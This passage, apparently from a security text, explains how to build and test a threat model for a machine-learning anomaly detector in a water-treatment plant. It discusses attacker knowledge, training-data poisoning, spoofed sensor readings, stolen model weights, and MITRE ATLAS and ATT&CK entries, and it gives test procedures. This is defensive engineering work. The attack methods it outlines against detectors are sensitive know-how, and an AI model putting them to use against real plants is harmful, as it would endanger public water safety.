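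A fully informed attacker can do everything that an uninformed one with the same access can do, so a plant that withstands the informed attacker's best attack also withstands any attack by the uninformed one.

The objection is that this assumption can direct money and effort towards unlikely attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues and the survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggest that real attackers often know less and use simpler methods than researchers assume. If a utility's controllers accept commands from anyone and it can afford only one project this year, it gains little from a detector that resists optimised false readings.

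ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, grades each technique by the evidence for its use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade, Feasible, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has worked in a realistic demonstration, and Realized means that it has been used in a real incident. In the July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) grades altering a model's inputs by hand as Realized, but optimising them with full access to the model only as Demonstrated. These grades cover AI systems of every kind, so they are weak evidence about water plants.

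An attacker with full knowledge of the detector usually has other access too. An intruder who copied the weights from a control-room server had access to that server, and could perhaps have raised the alarm threshold instead. Kravchik and colleagues combine full knowledge of the detector with control of a few sensors. This combination is plausible if the weights leaked from a vendor, but a state-backed group that can steal the weights may also be able to enter the network that their paper treats as out of reach.

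A study's conclusions depend on how much it assumes the attacker knows and on whether the attack succeeds. If a fully informed attacker succeeds, the detector has a weakness, but the study hasn't shown that anyone is likely to exploit it. If that attacker fails after a thorough search, the detector is probably safe from everyone with the same access. It is more alarming when a poorly informed attacker succeeds, because many intruders in that position could repeat the attack. If a poorly informed attacker fails, that proves little, because one who knows more might succeed. The detectors that Pasikhani and colleagues tested, for example, did far worse once the attacker knew how they worked.

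An engineer can test against an informed attacker to learn how far to trust the detector, and against an uninformed one to help decide what to fix first.

### What recent papers state and leave out

In their study of contaminated training data, Ozbek and colleagues state most of what a reader needs: what the attacker knows (the features and the general design of the detector), when the attacker can act, how many records the attacker can add or change, and which data stay clean. They also explain that their supply of attack records is a resource for the experiment, which a real intruder may not have.

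This threat model does not specify where the attacker is. The false records could come from compromised logs, labelling errors, altered historian records or careless merging of files. That is reasonable in a study of how much damage false records do, but a plant's operators can't use it to decide which link to protect.

Pasikhani and colleagues are much more specific about the attacker's position, which is at the PLC, at the remote equipment that connects the PLC to sensors and valves, or between the two. They list several ways to reach these positions without exploiting the software flaws they cite, including a device wired into the cable and a badly configured switch. They also exclude detectors that check physical invariants (relationships that should always hold, such as a mass balance), so their results don't apply to plants that use such detectors.

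Their account of the attacker's knowledge is less consistent. The black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector's design, parameters or inputs, yet the attacker's listed capabilities include using partial knowledge of the detector's model. They also include interfering with set points and level readings, although the attack only delays messages.

In *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) built a data set for testing detectors by attacking a small controller connected to a simulated chemical reactor. They recorded network traffic, process readings and system logs from the controller and the supervisory computer. In their threat model, they list what an attacker may do to the network, the computers and the process, but they set no budgets, exclude nothing and don't state what the attacker knows about the detector.

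The four attack campaigns fill some of these gaps. In one, a noisy intruder scans the network and floods it with traffic. In another, an insider replaces the controller's program, then restores the original and wipes the historian's records of the incident. A baseline detector that combined the different kinds of data caught all 32 attack events, with a false-positive rate of 1.40%.

However, the threat model allows the attacker to gain higher privileges on a computer but does not specify whether they can then edit its system logs. An attacker who could edit the logs would control part of the detector's evidence, and the result of 32 out of 32 might not hold.

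### Where to look for threats

Published checklists help an engineer find threats that a diagram of the plant might not suggest. One is Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which extends the usual idea of a trust boundary, the line where data pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Reviewers who follow it should assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and their supplier.

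Their review questions work well for a plant. One is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others are whether engineers can trace a bad record to where it entered the data, and whether they can return to an earlier version of the model. A utility that can't return to an earlier version would have to run without its detector while someone retrains it.

Some of the advice needs changing. Marshall and colleagues describe poisoning as the injection of outlying samples and suggest daily checks for changes in the data. A check that compares only consecutive days could miss the gradual poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues designed. The guidance also suggests handling floods of false alarms by limiting the number of alerts from any one source, but in a plant that could suppress the one alarm about a real tank overflow.

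MITRE has another catalogue for attacks on the plant itself, ATT&CK for ICS, which describes how intruders attack industrial control systems. Its entries are sometimes renamed. The one that older papers call "Spoof Reporting Message" became "Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message" in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). By October, the catalogue had 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques, and MITRE had added an entry on a campaign against American water utilities.

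MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) describes false readings sent to hide an attack or distract operators. Its example is the Maroochy water breach, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and the central computer. The entry lists nine kinds of equipment as targets, including PLCs and operator screens, but no field sensors, so an engineer who relied on that list alone could overlook the sensor LIT-101.

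One detection method in the same entry looks for a device whose reading disagrees with an independent measurement and whose hardware address does not match. A genuine sensor that has been hijacked still has the right address, so a plant should investigate a disagreement even when the address matches.

ATLAS covers the model and its data. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report monthly updates and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with a focus on AI agents and large language models. Those additions matter less for a detector that reads tank levels, but several older entries fit it well. The table matches ATLAS and ATT&CK entries to parts of the water plant. The ATT&CK entries have no evidence grade.

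| Threat in the water plant | Closest entry | Catalogue | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT-101 measures a false physical signal | Physical Environment Access | ATLAS | Demonstrated |
| False readings reach SCADA | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | ATT&CK for ICS | – |
| The detector accepts false readings | Evade AI Model | ATLAS | Realized |
| Forged commands reach the PLC | Unauthorized Message: Command Message | ATT&CK for ICS | – |
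| False records enter the training data | Training Data Poisoning | ATLAS | Realized |
| Someone changes the model file | Manipulate AI Model | ATLAS | Realized |
| Someone steals the weights | Full AI Model Access | ATLAS | Demonstrated |

None of these entries includes a limit on how many sensors an attacker can alter or for how long, so the engineer has to get those limits from the plant.

### A threat model for the water plant

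This example uses equipment names from SWaT, but the rest of the plant is invented. LIT-101 sends a plain electrical signal to the PLC through an outdoor duct. Gateways encrypt and authenticate the traffic between the PLC and the control room, where an autoencoder monitors the readings and can raise an alarm but can't control any equipment. Once a month, a vendor retrains the autoencoder on the historian's records, which the plant encrypts and signs before sending.

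The tank also has a float switch, wired directly to the inlet valve, that closes the valve at 1,000 mm whatever the PLC commands. An operator reads a glass gauge on the side of the tank once per eight-hour shift.

The attacker's goal is to push the tank's level above 1,000 mm or below 200 mm before anyone notices. The example follows the case where the level goes too high. The low-level case needs its own tests because the float switch does not stop the tank from running empty.

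**Knowledge.** The attacker knows the detector's weights and threshold, the tank's size and the PLC's program. They don't have the plant's secret keys, and they can't see live readings on links they haven't reached.

Data cross a **trust boundary** where the outdoor cable enters the PLC's cabinet, where they pass from one gateway to the other, and where they move between the plant and the vendor.

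**Access, budgets and claims.** The table includes a break-in at the PLC, because the gateways can't protect against false readings from the PLC itself.

| Place | Attacker can read | Attacker can change | Budget | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor link | LIT-101 | LIT-101, to any value in its range | One sensor, up to eight hours at a time | An alarm or the gauge reading exposes the attack before the tank reaches 1,000 mm |
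| First-stage PLC, after a break-in | All first-stage readings | All first-stage readings and commands | One PLC of six, up to eight hours | The float switch closes the valve at 1,000 mm even if the detector fails |
| Supervisory link | Message sizes and timing | Nothing, but can block or delay messages | Unlimited blocking | The screen shows "no data" within five seconds |
| Command link | Message sizes and timing | Nothing, but can block or delay messages | Unlimited blocking | The PLC rejects forged, altered and old commands |
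| Training-data link | Message sizes and timing | Nothing after signing, but false LIT-101 readings can enter earlier | 5% of each month's records for six months | Recall on a reserved set of attacks falls by no more than five percentage points |
| Model-delivery link | The model file | The whole file | Unlimited attempts | The plant rejects unsigned, altered and outdated files, including those with a changed threshold |

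**Exclusions.** Each exclusion needs a reason that someone can check:

- *Control of all six PLCs.* No detector that only monitors their data could reliably catch a perfect simulation. The plant relies on the float switch and the gauge instead.
- *Tampering with the float switch or gauge.* Both are in a locked hall with staff on duty. If the utility starts running the plant remotely, this exclusion no longer holds.
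- *Forged signatures.* This exclusion depends on the algorithms in the gateways and signing software. After the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, it needs a review date and a named person responsible for the review.

A dishonest vendor is not on the list, because the vendor's signature does not protect against one. The plant therefore tests each new model on recorded attacks that the vendor has never seen.

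### Where the eight-hour budget comes from

Suppose the control room also runs a mass-balance check on the tank. If the check tolerates an imbalance of $q$ and the tank has cross-section $A$, the time an attacker needs to introduce a false offset $d$ is at least

$$t = \frac{A\,d}{q}.$$

The PLC closes the valve at a reported 800 mm, so an offset of 200 mm is enough to bring the true level to 1,000 mm. The attacker needs 51 minutes to reach that offset, given a cross-section of 1.5 square metres and the tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour that Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues used. An operator who reads the gauge once per shift would probably be too late to intervene.

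If the engineers can tighten the tolerance to 0.025 cubic metres an hour, which is 1% of a flow of 2.5, the attacker needs 12 hours. In eight hours, they can introduce an offset of about 133 mm, and the PLC closes the valve at a true level of 933 mm. The claim for the sensor link then holds, provided that the operator compares the gauge with the screen. (If the flow meter's own error is 1% in the attacker's favour, the attacker can work twice as fast, and the operator would have to read the gauge every four hours.)

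The gauge also helps when an attacker blocks readings. MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* recommends getting them through a separate channel, such as a radio call from a technician who can read the equipment on site.

### Testing the claims

Testing the sensor link requires the PLC's real program connected to a simulated tank, because a false level changes what the PLC does next and recorded data can't show that response. The test also needs an attack program that is written with knowledge of the detector and sets how fast LIT-101's readings shift. Each run should start from a different plant state, including pump restarts and changes of target level.

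If the attack fails in all of $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 runs, that is just under 5%. The limit applies only to this attack program and to starting states like those in the test. A better program might succeed every time, so the engineers should also record which search methods they tried and how long each ran.

To test the PLC break-in, the engineers can open the inlet valve while replaying old readings from the first stage or sending false ones generated by an autoencoder. They should count how often the detector raises an alarm, but the claim depends on the float switch, which they have to test with real water. To test tampering with the training data, they can retrain the detector six times on records with false LIT-101 readings in stretches of less than eight hours, measuring recall after each round. The remaining links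 need simpler tests, such as sending the PLC yesterday's command or giving the control room last month's model.

A failed attack may also mean that the attack program has a bug. To rule this out, the engineers can switch off the mass-balance check in the simulation and run the sensor-link attack again without the gauge readings. If the tank still never reaches 1,000 mm, they need to repair the attack program before they can count its failures as evidence that the detector works.
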